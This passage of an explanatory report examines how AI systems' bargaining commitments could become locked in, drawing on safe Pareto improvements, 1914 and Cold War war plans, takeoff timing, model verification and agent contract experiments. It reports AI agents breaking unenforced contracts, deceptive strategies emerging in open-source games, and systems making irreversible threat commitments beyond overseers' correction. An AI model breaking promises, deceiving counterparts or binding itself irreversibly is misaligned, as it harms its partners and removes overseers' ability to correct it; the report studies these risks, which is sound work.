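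But DiGiovanni now acknowledges two problems. B might set its demands using only a crude fact about A, such as whether A uses SPIs at all, because it fears that studying A more closely would leave it open to exploitation. And the more elaborate program in the 2024 paper offers its fallback without the condition just described, so a rival has little to lose by demanding more. He thinks a conditional offer would fix this, but hasn't confirmed it formally. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds when agents don't commit simultaneously, though this also needs checking.

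### Choosing the same improvement

Renegotiation can reproduce the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose A and B both want to replace the doomsday device with a lottery over who controls the successor. A proposes even odds, while B proposes odds that reflect its larger demand. If their programs require identical proposals, renegotiation fails and B triggers the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this risk by having each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each set can depend on the other side's program. Otherwise, an agent that accepts a modest fallback might get only that, even from a rival that would have agreed to something better. The agents still need the same selection rule, but their interests don't conflict over which one, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under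 the other's rule.

Giving players more ways to improve an outcome can also give them more to disagree about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated random two-player games with three to nine actions per player, 50,000 of each size. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among SPIs harder, because players could use payments to shift gains from one to the other. Random games are weak evidence of how often real disputes between AI systems would allow an SPI, but the trade-off probably applies there too.

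### When cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

An SPI improves on any given pair of strategies, but agents may choose different strategies because they expect the SPI to apply. Suppose everyone knows that a clash in the 100-unit game will now give each side 40. A system that commits to 60 gets 60 if the other holds back and 40 if the other also commits. A system that holds back gets 50 or 40 in the same two cases, so committing is never worse. If both commit, each gets 40, which is less than the 47.5 that each averaged in the old equilibrium with real fights.

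A rival that foresees this will want assurance before it takes part. DiGiovanni discusses two standards the rival might apply. *Participation independence* requires A to make the same demands whether or not B joins. *Foreknowledge independence* requires A to make the demands it would have made had it known in advance that B would not join.

A could meet the first standard but fail the second. It might demand 60 from B whether or not B joins, but only because it expected B to join. Had it known that B would refuse, it would have demanded 50. If B does refuse and has committed to an even split, the two end up in a conflict that A would have avoided by demanding 50. In the setting of the 2024 paper, the first standard and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make agents want to take part. Some researchers think the second standard is also necessary, though DiGiovanni says the precise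 argument for it is less clear.

### How the option could be lost

All of these methods depend on steps that agents or developers take before a dispute escalates. An agent can most easily lose them by making an unconditional commitment first. If A has already built a device that fires unless A receives 60 units, and the device checks nothing else, B's proposals for milder outcomes will have no effect. A could have kept its demand and added a renegotiation clause when it designed the device, but a system that hurries to commit may never consider this.

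An agent that is free to adopt a surrogate goal can still do so too late, because rivals may refuse to accept the goal if they suspect that the agent inflated its demands beforehand. DiGiovanni thinks the order of these steps is more likely to matter if rivals insist on foreknowledge independence.

Delay could also be a mistake if SPIs are harder to arrange once one side has moved. A cautious agent that puts off every commitment could then end up moving second and lose the chance to arrange one. "Commit to nothing yet" is therefore not a safe rule for developers, at least until researchers understand how the order of moves affects the incentives.

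Developers could also remove the option by accident. The ban on changing a system's values without human approval, described earlier, could do this if nobody was left to approve a surrogate goal. It would block the version of an SPI that rivals could most easily verify, but not necessarily every version, since a system can respond to threats as if it had a surrogate goal without changing what it values.

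### The 2026 agenda's forecast and its tests

DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use SPIs by default, but he argues for acting now because of possible exceptions. He suggests that general progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and that systems might adopt SPIs only after a conflict has begun. He puts less weight on the second danger because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to implement it.

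The measures DiGiovanni has in mind are therefore modest. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to collect scenarios in which the option disappears and turn them into a checklist for developers and AI systems. Developers could also include good material on SPIs in training data. He concedes that a checklist would help little if most of the danger comes from commitment races, which are hard to influence reliably.

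The agenda also includes plans to test current models. Some tests would check whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment that rules out SPIs, including when a user asks for one, or fails to suggest an SPI where it would clearly help. Others would examine the model's reasoning: whether it can recognise an SPI after reading a definition, whether it treats disputed questions as settled, and whether it looks for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment when it has the time and tools. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents.

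DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. His informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given plenty of background material. His follow-up guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), describes a workflow, next steps and which failures he considers unambiguously bad, but its abstract gives no results. Without failure rates, the worry that early systems will carelessly give up the option rests mainly on theory and on hypothetical cases such as the ban on value change.

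## Military commitments that hardened before a crisis

Much of the lock-in argument relies on theory and hypothetical cases, but states have often limited their own options before a crisis. A war plan resembles a bargaining policy because officers decide years ahead what the state will do if talks fail. Political leaders may learn only during the crisis how much of the plan they can still change. The best-known example is the outbreak of the First World War.

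### What the German war plan fixed

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally.

Germany expected to fight both France and Russia. Its plan, named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, relied on Russia being slow to mobilise (call up its reservists and move them to the frontier by rail). Seven of Germany's eight armies would attack in the west and try to defeat France before Russia was ready. The General Staff had also kept a plan for deploying mainly against Russia. *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, an article in the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, reports that the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, cancelled that plan in 1913. Germany could then no longer fight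 Russia without first attacking France. Its political leaders had approved the military's planning.

The plan also made mobilisation almost the same thing as attack. Germany, unlike other powers, could not mobilise and wait. One of the main reasons was that its troops needed the Belgian railway junction at Liège with its bridges and tunnels intact, so they had to seize it before Belgium could prepare. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, notes that the planners kept the need to seize Liège so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it, and possibly the Kaiser didn't either.

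Keeping the Liège plan secret gave Germany a chance of surprise, but it also meant Germany could not use the plan to win concessions, because foreign governments did not know about it.

### Russia's choice between partial and general mobilisation

On 28 July, Russia announced that it would mobilise the next day against Austria-Hungary alone. Its generals then told ministers that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation. Improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables, and the chief of staff said that general mobilisation would be impossible once a partial one had begun. Russia's leaders now saw a choice between full mobilisation and retreat, and on 30 July they chose full mobilisation.

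Van Evera suspects that the officers exaggerated the difficulty. He infers that they had never planned a partial mobilisation because they thought it dangerous, and that having a plan ready might have tempted ministers to use it. They expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, so they thought it reckless to leave the German frontier open. By his account they were right, because Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilisation, before it knew about the full one. A more flexible Russian plan might therefore have changed nothing.

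Russia's leaders also overestimated how well they could hide their preparations. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, seems to have thought Russia could mobilise without Germany noticing at once. On the first morning of mobilisation, the German ambassador arrived at Sazonov's ministry with one of the red posters that called up the reservists. Van Evera calculates that governments detected most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so moving first gained a state two to four days at most. Many officials believed that a lead of one to three days could decide the war.

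### The Kaiser's request on 1 August

On 1 August 1914, the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the army east, against Russia only. The German ambassador in London had given Berlin the impression that Britain might stay neutral, which 1914-1918-online attributes to a misunderstanding. Moltke refused, replying that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that an army sent east would be a disorganised mob without supplies.

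Much of this was true. The staff had no current plan for an eastern deployment, and it could not write new timetables for millions of men overnight. But Van Evera notes that many observers think German officers, too, exaggerated how hard it was to change course. After the war, Hermann von Staab, who had run the army's railway section, claimed he could have moved four armies east within about two weeks. He was defending his department's reputation and never had to try it, so his claim doesn't prove Moltke wrong. Still, it shows that experts could disagree about what was possible, and the Kaiser had no way to check Moltke's answer at the time.

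Rigidity was also partly a design choice. Austria-Forum's *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's war, describes Austro-Hungarian troop transports that could stop or change direction, up to a certain point, without losing much time. Germany could have kept an alternative to its western plan by continuing to update the eastern one, since the General Staff rewrote its mobilisation orders every year anyway. This would have been fairly easy in any spring before the crisis, but the western plan was very hard to change on 1 August 1914.

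The episode is weaker evidence about the cause of the war than its fame suggests. Germany declared war on Russia that same day, so an eastern deployment might have made the war smaller but could not have prevented it. The hope of British neutrality also ended within hours.

### War by timetable or a deliberate risk

In 1954, the historian A. J. P. Taylor portrayed the outbreak of the First World War as a largely automatic process that took decisions out of politicians' hands, according to RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011). He called his 1969 book on the crisis before the war *War by Timetable*.

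Van Evera accepts that the plans mattered and asks why officers wrote them that way. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, yet European armies convinced themselves that attackers would win quickly, a belief Van Evera calls the cult of the offensive. The French general Ferdinand Foch used arithmetic to argue that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. His calculation didn't account for defenders shooting from trenches at men crossing open ground.

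Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, puts more weight on the organisational biases of military planners, which led them to favour attack despite the evidence. In either version, a false belief made inflexible plans look prudent, because if a small head start would win the war, keeping a slower and more limited option would be wasted effort. Like the updateless system, the officers had a policy that was sensible given their prior beliefs but that better evidence would have shown to be ruinous.

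But some of them knew more than this theory assumes. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), an exchange among historians and political scientists, Trachtenberg cites research showing that Moltke and some of his colleagues feared a long and gruelling war. Some General Staff studies had concluded that Germany could not surround and destroy the French army. Moltke still favoured war because he expected that in two or three years Russia would be too strong to fight.

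Trachtenberg also doubts that the timetables overwhelmed the politicians. Russia began secret preparations for mobilisation on 26 July, and he argues that its leaders would have acted openly if they had thought these measures harmless. They understood that Germany's plan depended on striking before Russia was ready. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) similarly describes Bethmann's policy as a "calculated risk", in which he backed a local war against Serbia knowing that it might become a continental one.

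Trachtenberg grants that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded, but adds that fear of war had started those negotiations. At three in the morning on 30 July, after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation, Bethmann demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Van Evera thinks the same news led Germany to attack. The two accounts may describe different people in Berlin, or the same people changing their minds. Either way, they make it hard to say whether a milder Russian step would have helped.

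Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, thinks the order of the mobilisations is a distraction, because Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. If he is right, a more flexible plan would not have prevented war, and 1914 offers little evidence about lock-in. If Trachtenberg is right, leaders understood the risk they were taking, much like a system that commits to 60 knowing that its rival may have done the same. Only in Taylor's reading did leaders lose control to the plans. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016) calls each consensus in this century-long debate "fragile and short-lived", so the lock-in argument should not depend on any one reading.

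It is safer to conclude only that officers in both Germany and Russia had failed to keep a limited option available, and that political leaders found this out when they asked for one.

### Four Cold War commitments

Later military commitments were often easier to revise.

| Commitment | Made | What leaders learned later | Revision | Cost of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single US nuclear war plan | 1960 | They could not safely use only part of it | Broad options in 1962, smaller ones from 1974 | Years of replanning |
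| NATO's massive retaliation | 1954–57 | Soviet missiles could reach American cities | Flexible response, 1967 | A long dispute among allies |
| US Jupiter missiles in Turkey | 1957–59 | The missiles were vulnerable and nearly obsolete | Withdrawal by April 1963 | A secret deal and Turkish unease |
| Soviet Perimeter system | In service by 1985 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

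The American nuclear war plan of 1960 would have sent more than 3,000 weapons against the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China if US forces had time to prepare. China would have been attacked even if it had stayed out of the war. In September 1961, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned President Kennedy that carrying out only part of the plan would be very risky, and that the military had no effective way to rework it quickly after the order to attack. Moltke had given the Kaiser much the same warning, but Kennedy received his in peacetime. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already ordered changes, and the next version let a president spare China or hold back attacks on cities. The attack options were still enormous, so the Nixon administration asked for smaller ones.

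NATO's *massive retaliation* was a threat to answer even a non-nuclear attack with early and heavy use of nuclear weapons. The threat became harder to believe once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. In 1962 McNamara urged the allies to adopt what became *flexible response*, under which NATO would first respond to an attack with smaller steps. Many Europeans feared that a milder threat would be a weaker deterrent, or that the United States wanted a way to confine a war to Europe. NATO did not adopt the new strategy until December 1967, after France had left its military command. The strategy was still vague about when NATO would use nuclear weapons, which helped the allies accept it.

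The United States stayed committed to deploying Jupiter missiles in Turkey after its own officials had come to doubt their value. The missiles stood above ground and took time to fuel, so an enemy could easily destroy them before launch. American officials considered cancelling the deployment in 1961, but Turkey objected and they did not want to look weak. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. The United States therefore gave up under pressure something it had already wanted to give up. The concession mattered little militarily, since submarines could take over the missiles' role, but Kennedy thought an open trade would damage the alliance.

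Perimeter was a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the Soviet leadership. According to former Soviet officers, it worked only if the leaders activated it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. The designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The system may have made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch at the first warning. But the Soviet Union did not announce it, so, like the Liège plan, it could not deter anyone who did not know about it. Russian officers have since said it is still in service, and outsiders cannot tell how its rules have changed.

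### Crises that did not end in war

People study 1914 because it ended in catastrophe, but governments had managed earlier Balkan crises without a general war, as the moderator of Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014) observed. In 1912, by Van Evera's account, Austria-Hungary secretly mobilised on the Russian border and Russian intelligence missed it. If rigid plans and secret preparations made war automatic, a general war should have started then.

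A crisis that ends peacefully can still make the parties quicker to commit in the next one. The discovery horrified the Russian army, which resolved not to let Austria-Hungary surprise it again, and this made Russia less willing to wait in July 1914.

Commitments that leaders quietly revise also leave less trace than those that end in war. Kennedy's aides did not openly confirm the Jupiter deal until the late 1980s, so for a quarter of a century much of the public saw the crisis as a victory for standing firm, though both sides had given something up. Had the deal stayed secret, historians might still count the Jupiters as evidence that commitments survive a crisis. Routine changes to war plans attract even less notice, so a list of famous crises probably overstates how rigid commitments are.

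The Cold War record could mislead in the opposite direction. If an inflexible nuclear plan had led to a full-scale war, few people might be left to study it, so the surviving cases look reassuring. A fairer sample would include every major war plan in force over several decades, whether or not war followed. Researchers could then count how often leaders learned of a serious fault, how often they fixed it and how long that took. Many of the relevant archives remain closed, and the few cases here are not enough to estimate how often leaders fixed such faults.

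### What carries over to AI systems

Options could disappear with AI systems as they did in 1914. Developers might stop maintaining a limited response because they never expect to need it, then learn during a dispute that their system can only carry out its full threat or give in. Like Bethmann, overseers could be responsible for negotiations but unaware of a step that makes delay impossible. If rival developers keep their systems' policies secret, each will plan around guesses about the others, as the general staffs did.

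Other features of these cases apply less well to AI. In September 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and reported it as false. An AI system that carries out its own commitment may have no person in Petrov's position who can intervene between the decision and the act, unless its developer adds one. Human refusal is not always a safeguard, though, since Moltke's refusal helped keep the larger war on course.

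Russia ordered general mobilisation at six in the evening on 30 July 1914, and Berlin did not have reliable confirmation until shortly before noon the next day. AI systems that can inspect each other might confirm such a step in seconds, which would remove much of the fear of secret preparation. Faster verification would not help with a rival that had deliberately avoided inspecting the other side before committing itself.

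Governments also had to consider their own publics and potential allies. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash would make it look like the aggressor. An AI system has no voters, so it might back down more easily than a government would. It might also have less reason to let the other side move first, unless the people it serves want to avoid looking like the aggressor.

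Bethmann had less than two days between learning of Russia's partial mobilisation and receiving confirmation of general mobilisation, and he failed to restrain Austria-Hungary. The most worrying difference is that overseers of AI systems may have even less time, so they would need to restore the missing options in peacetime, as McNamara began to do in 1961.

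## Takeoff speed and the timing of commitment ability

Whether overseers of AI systems would have time to restore missing options depends on the order of three dates:

- **C** is the date when AI systems can make commitments that their rivals believe.
- **U** is the date when whoever sets those commitments (a developer, a government or the system itself) understands bargaining well enough to set them sensibly.
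- **R** is the date after which nobody can correct a mistake.

The case for early work is strongest if C and R both come before U. Systems then bind themselves before anyone knows how to do it safely, and by the time someone understands the mistake, nobody can fix it. The case is weak if U comes first, because whoever sets the commitments will know enough to include safeguards such as a renegotiation clause. If the order is C, U, R, systems may make bad commitments for a while, but people can still withdraw the ones that have not yet done harm.

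Dispositions such as spite can become fixed whether or not a rival believes in them, so only U and R matter for them. An early U would not guarantee peace. In the 100-unit game, both sides understand the game perfectly but may still fight because neither knows what the other has done.

### Two invented timetables

The dates below are invented. They count months from the point when AI systems match human AI researchers.

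| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| C: rivals believe commitments | 4 | 30 |
| U: bargaining is well understood | 11 | 48 |
| R: correction is no longer possible | 8 | 120 |

In the fast takeoff, people gain the necessary understanding three months too late. In the slow takeoff, AI systems spend 18 months making commitments that nobody fully understands, but people then have six years to revise them.

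A fast takeoff strengthens the argument only if it shortens the time to C and R by a larger factor than the time to U. If everything in the slow takeoff happened ten times as fast, C would fall in month 3, U around month 5 and R in month 12, so understanding would still arrive in time.

That could happen, because AI systems can test faster code or better chips directly, while it is hard to tell whether a theory of bargaining is right. But the opposite could also happen if armies and legislatures are slow to hand over authority while AI researchers work through decades of bargaining theory in weeks. If U moved from month 11 to month 3 in the fast example, most of the urgency would disappear.

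The length of the gap also affects what early research can achieve. In the fast example, work that brought U forward by four months would put it before R. With a three-year gap, the same work would still leave U far too late, though partial understanding might prevent some of the worst commitments.

### What moves each date

C depends on how well rivals can check a system's code, hardware and training. Several works point out the difficulties. *Conditional Recall* (2025), for example, notes that committing through source code is problematic when others cannot fully inspect the code or its owner can change it after the inspection.

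Rivals may also doubt a commitment. Suppose B has made no commitment of its own, and there is a probability *b* that it believes A is committed to demanding 60. If B believes this, it yields and A gets 60. If B doesn't, it insists on an even split, they fight, and A gets 10. Committing therefore gets A 10 + 50*b* on average, which is more than the 50 from an even split only when *b* is above 0.8.

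At *b* = 0.7, A does not commit and nobody fights. At *b* = 0.85, A commits and 15 per cent of these encounters end in a fight. At *b* = 1, A commits and B always yields. Better verification can therefore increase conflict before reducing it, which is one way Clifton's warning about partial increases in credibility could come true.

C may also come earlier for some commitments than for others. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but also make threats more efficient. A crude threat may need only a law or an automatic device that a rival can see. A promise to compromise with any rival that follows a similar rule requires each side to understand the other's policy. If crude threats become credible first, systems will be able to commit to fighting before they can make the conditional commitments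 that would help them avoid it.

AI help with research could bring U forward, but the understanding has to reach the people or systems that set the commitments. A research group might solve a problem years before a defence ministry hears of the solution.

R arrives when developers lose the power to retrain or replace a system, when a government gives the system authority that nobody can revoke, or when the system does something irreversible. A company might still be able to correct its AI purchasing agent long after a ministry has lost control of a weapons system.

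### A fast takeoff may leave no equals

A fast takeoff could put one developer so far ahead that its system has no equal to bargain with. The first premise of the lock-in argument would then be false, though there might be other reasons to worry about such a system.

But rivals may see this coming. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, so that a fight would leave each with 10 units, but A expects B to be strong enough next year to leave it with nothing. A then does better by fighting now. Clifton suggests that a rising power could prevent such a war by committing to limit its growth or to compensate the weaker side. If B could bind itself to leave A 20 units and keep 80, both would do better by waiting. An early C would help, because the promise works only if A believes it.

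### Close races and successive releases

Torges compares AI developers to two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If one visibly chooses first, the other will follow, but if they choose at the same time, they may end up at different concerts.

A close race resembles simultaneous choice, because each developer decides how its system will bargain before seeing what the other has chosen. In Torges's model, coordination is nearly guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer may soon have no serious rivals anyway.

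Successive releases let developers learn by trial and error. Two companies might release early systems that deal badly with each other, then adjust later versions until the systems are compatible. This could happen before U even if the companies don't know why the changes worked. Torges thinks the chance of this depends heavily on how fast and how continuously AI develops. Early failures must also be small enough to survive and similar enough to later disputes for the lessons to apply.

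But repeated encounters also give each side a reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose two systems will meet ten times. One arrangement gives A 60 and B 40, the other reverses the shares, and failure to agree leaves each with 10. If B holds out in the first round instead of accepting 40, it loses 30. If A then gives way, B gains an extra 20 in each of the remaining nine rounds. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance that A gives way is above one in six. If only one round remained afterwards, holding out would never be worthwhile.

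Torges suggests requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones in a closed environment. Later developers would then adapt to the first system, but he warns that this could make developers race to release first so that everyone else has to adapt to them.

### Powerful but still opaque

Clifton worries that before C, early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another. Reaching C would make it easier for systems to prove their strength or promise peace, but they could still make incompatible commitments. C can therefore make some causes of conflict less serious and others more serious, so it isn't simply the date when danger begins.

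Takeoff speed affects whether systems can become transparent without falling too far behind their rivals. Suppose a system needs two months to build a successor that rivals can inspect, and makes no other progress during that time. If capabilities double every two months, a rival that started out equally capable will be twice as capable by the end. If they double every two years, the rival will be only about 6 per cent ahead. A system might therefore reasonably accept the delay only if takeoff is slow.

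Early systems may also be unable to examine their own reasoning well enough to foresee a conflict. The ability to do damage would then arrive before both C and U. Delaying C would not make this period safe, because a war can start without any commitment.

### Proving which model is running

A rival that inspects a copy of a system needs evidence that the copy is genuine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews one way to provide it, the *zero-knowledge proof*. A developer publishes a short mathematical fingerprint of its model, then attaches to each answer a proof that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof within seconds without learning the model's weights.

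Producing such proofs is slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. They also list a much faster system, which reportedly proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer reviewed. Trusted hardware, meaning chips that certify what they run, is fast but requires users to trust the manufacturer. Two rival states might not find a manufacturer they both trust.

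*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by checking random samples of the computation. Even so, one type of proof took about 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. By default, the method can accept a response even if the provider has replaced just under half of its tokens. The method is meant to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, and Song does not claim that it catches small changes to the text. But in a negotiation, changing one word could turn an acceptance into a refusal. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens from a half to a tenth would make proofs take roughly 6.6 times as much work.

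Proofs can also cover the result of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes certificates that take 41 to 59 seconds to produce for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and less than half a second to check. According to Xia and colleagues, each certificate shows that a particular model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. An auditor might be able to include bargaining problems, but a good score on them would not show how the model would behave in an unfamiliar crisis.

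All these methods concern what a model has computed or how well it performs, and none of them stops the developer from replacing the model at any time. A believable commitment also needs something that keeps the model, or at least its demand, in place until the dispute is over.

### Reading a rival's strategy

In theory, agents can cooperate by reading each other's programs, but this has worked poorly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played randomly. Checking for identical code is easier, but it fails if someone rewrites a program without changing what it does.

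Language models can instead interpret what a strategy means. Glass wrote nine strategies in ordinary English for a game in which one player reads the other's strategy, then either shares a sum equally or keeps all of it. A language model interpreted what each strategy implied. Strategies that shared with cooperators and refused to share with exploiters generally did best. But the model could misinterpret a strategy, and in this game losing a share reduces a player's payoff about five times as much as giving one.

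Glass told the model to apply each strategy as written, so no player had to prove that it would follow its strategy. The game also offers only one way to share, which leaves out the disagreement over terms that makes bargaining hard.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. Approximate interpretation could be risky when agents make threats. In the earlier calculation, there was more fighting when B was 85 per cent sure of A's commitment than when B was 70 per cent sure. Agents may also try to mislead those interpreting their policies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which players can see each other's code, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

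### Promises and enforced contracts

Today's AI agents often break promises that nothing enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on supply contracts over 11 simulated weeks. When their partner kept its side of the deal, the models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts most often as a customer, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the goods. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not solve the problem.

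The models were instructed to maximise their own gains, and only the partner's response could punish a breach. When the researchers told them not to break contracts first, or gave them incentives such as repeated dealings, the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that a model's promise is not yet a reliable commitment, but it does not show that models cannot be bound to their promises.

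Enforcement helps when the terms are clear. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a board game in which players could promise to pay for each other's moves. Six older or smaller models left about a third of these promises unmet on average, sometimes because they had run out of the right chips. When the players could first agree on a contract that a program enforced, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

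Vague contracts worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract and 79 per cent with one written as code. With a contract in ordinary language that another model had to interpret, both reached it in 46 per cent. The players seem to have relied too much on the contract and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

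*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to encourage cooperation among six recent models, which consistently defected against each other in one-off dilemmas. Binding payments and trusted mediators worked best. Repeated play was much less effective when the models' partners varied.

In these experiments, the game supplied the enforcement. Two companies under the same legal system may have courts or payment services that can do something similar, but rival states may have no one they both trust to enforce a deal. C could therefore be close for ordinary commercial agreements but still distant for complex agreements about military power.

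### What trends and forecasts leave open

General measures of AI progress do not show the order of the three dates. A *task horizon*, for example, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Researchers can measure it only on tasks with a clear test of success, and there is no agreed test of whether a system understands bargaining well enough to make permanent commitments. Longer horizons probably bring both C and U closer without showing which will come first, since AI systems that are better at research could work on both verification and bargaining theory.

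Forecasts of when AI will reach human level have the same limitation. Someone who expects it in three years and someone who expects it in thirty could agree on whether understanding will come in time.

The arrival date may still matter indirectly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* expects takeoff to be slower if full automation of AI research arrives around 2045 than if it comes sooner, and suggests that people might have a great deal of human-level AI labour to use during it. They would also have had two more decades to study the problem. All of this should help U arrive before R. But Forethought also expects AI to be deeply integrated into the economy and society by then, which could make a flawed system harder to withdraw and so bring R forward as well.

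## How bargaining lock-in differs from value lock-in and institutional lock-in

There is a larger literature on whether advanced AI could fix a whole society's values (value lock-in) or its system of government (institutional lock-in) for millions of years. The argument about bargaining policies is similar and uses some of the same terms, but it relies on different assumptions, so an objection to one may barely weaken the other.

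### How AI could keep a society's goals from changing

Past governments have changed course because their leaders died, because rebels or foreign armies overthrew the government, or because new technology favoured people with other values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these causes. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

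An institution could store its goals as a complete digital mind that judges new cases, and use error correction to preserve it exactly. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every bit, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks. If the errors are independent and the computer always restores the majority value, a given bit ends up wrong in about three checks per million. Copies on other continents protect against fires and earthquakes, which could destroy many copies at once.

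Storing a mind exactly doesn't stop its goals from drifting as it learns. If AGI holds its values the way people seem to, spread across many habits and intuitions, new experience might occasionally shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy of the original system to decide hard cases. The institution could brief several copies differently and compare their answers, and have less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. It could also shield the systems from any argument that kept changing their goals. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

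The institution must also survive its opponents, so the argument assumes that it has no military or economic rival. Loyal AI systems could do all its essential work and would far outnumber everyone else, so a strike or revolt would have little chance of bringing it down. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They say much less about whether anyone would build such an institution.

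The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that events this century are reasonably likely to have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. A government could secure permanent power in stages, using 10 years in power to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Lock-in also doesn't require a single ruler, because several powers could each keep what they have indefinitely if defending territory remains much easier than attacking it.

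A reader of MacAskill's short summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, offered a simpler version. Technological, economic and demographic change drives much of the change in values and institutions, so if it slows sharply after a period of rapid transformation, values and institutions will change more slowly too.

### Objections to permanence

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal minds would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it keeps changing and decaying. He adds that immortality does not produce a takeover, because a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI system leaping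 far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

The resetting procedure weakens the comparison with firms, since no company can bring back its founders as they were on the first day to judge the current managers. It doesn't address the objection about takeover, because a rival could still defeat an institution whose values never drifted.

Another critique, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), disputes MacAskill's claims that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows early flexibility followed by rigidity. In his later essay, MacAskill accepts that history so far has been one of constant change. He compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

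### Five points of comparison

| | Value lock-in | Institutional lock-in | Bargaining lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | What powerful actors want | Rules of government and their enforcement | How an agent deals with other agents |
| How long it must last to do the harm in question | Usually a very long time | Usually a very long time | Until one decisive dispute |
| Whether one actor is enough | Yes, if it dominates | Yes, if it dominates | No, at least two policies must clash |
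| Whether good values prevent the harm | Largely | Only if the rules serve them | Not reliably |
| Effect of competition | Mostly undermines it | Mostly undermines it | Can undermine or strengthen it |

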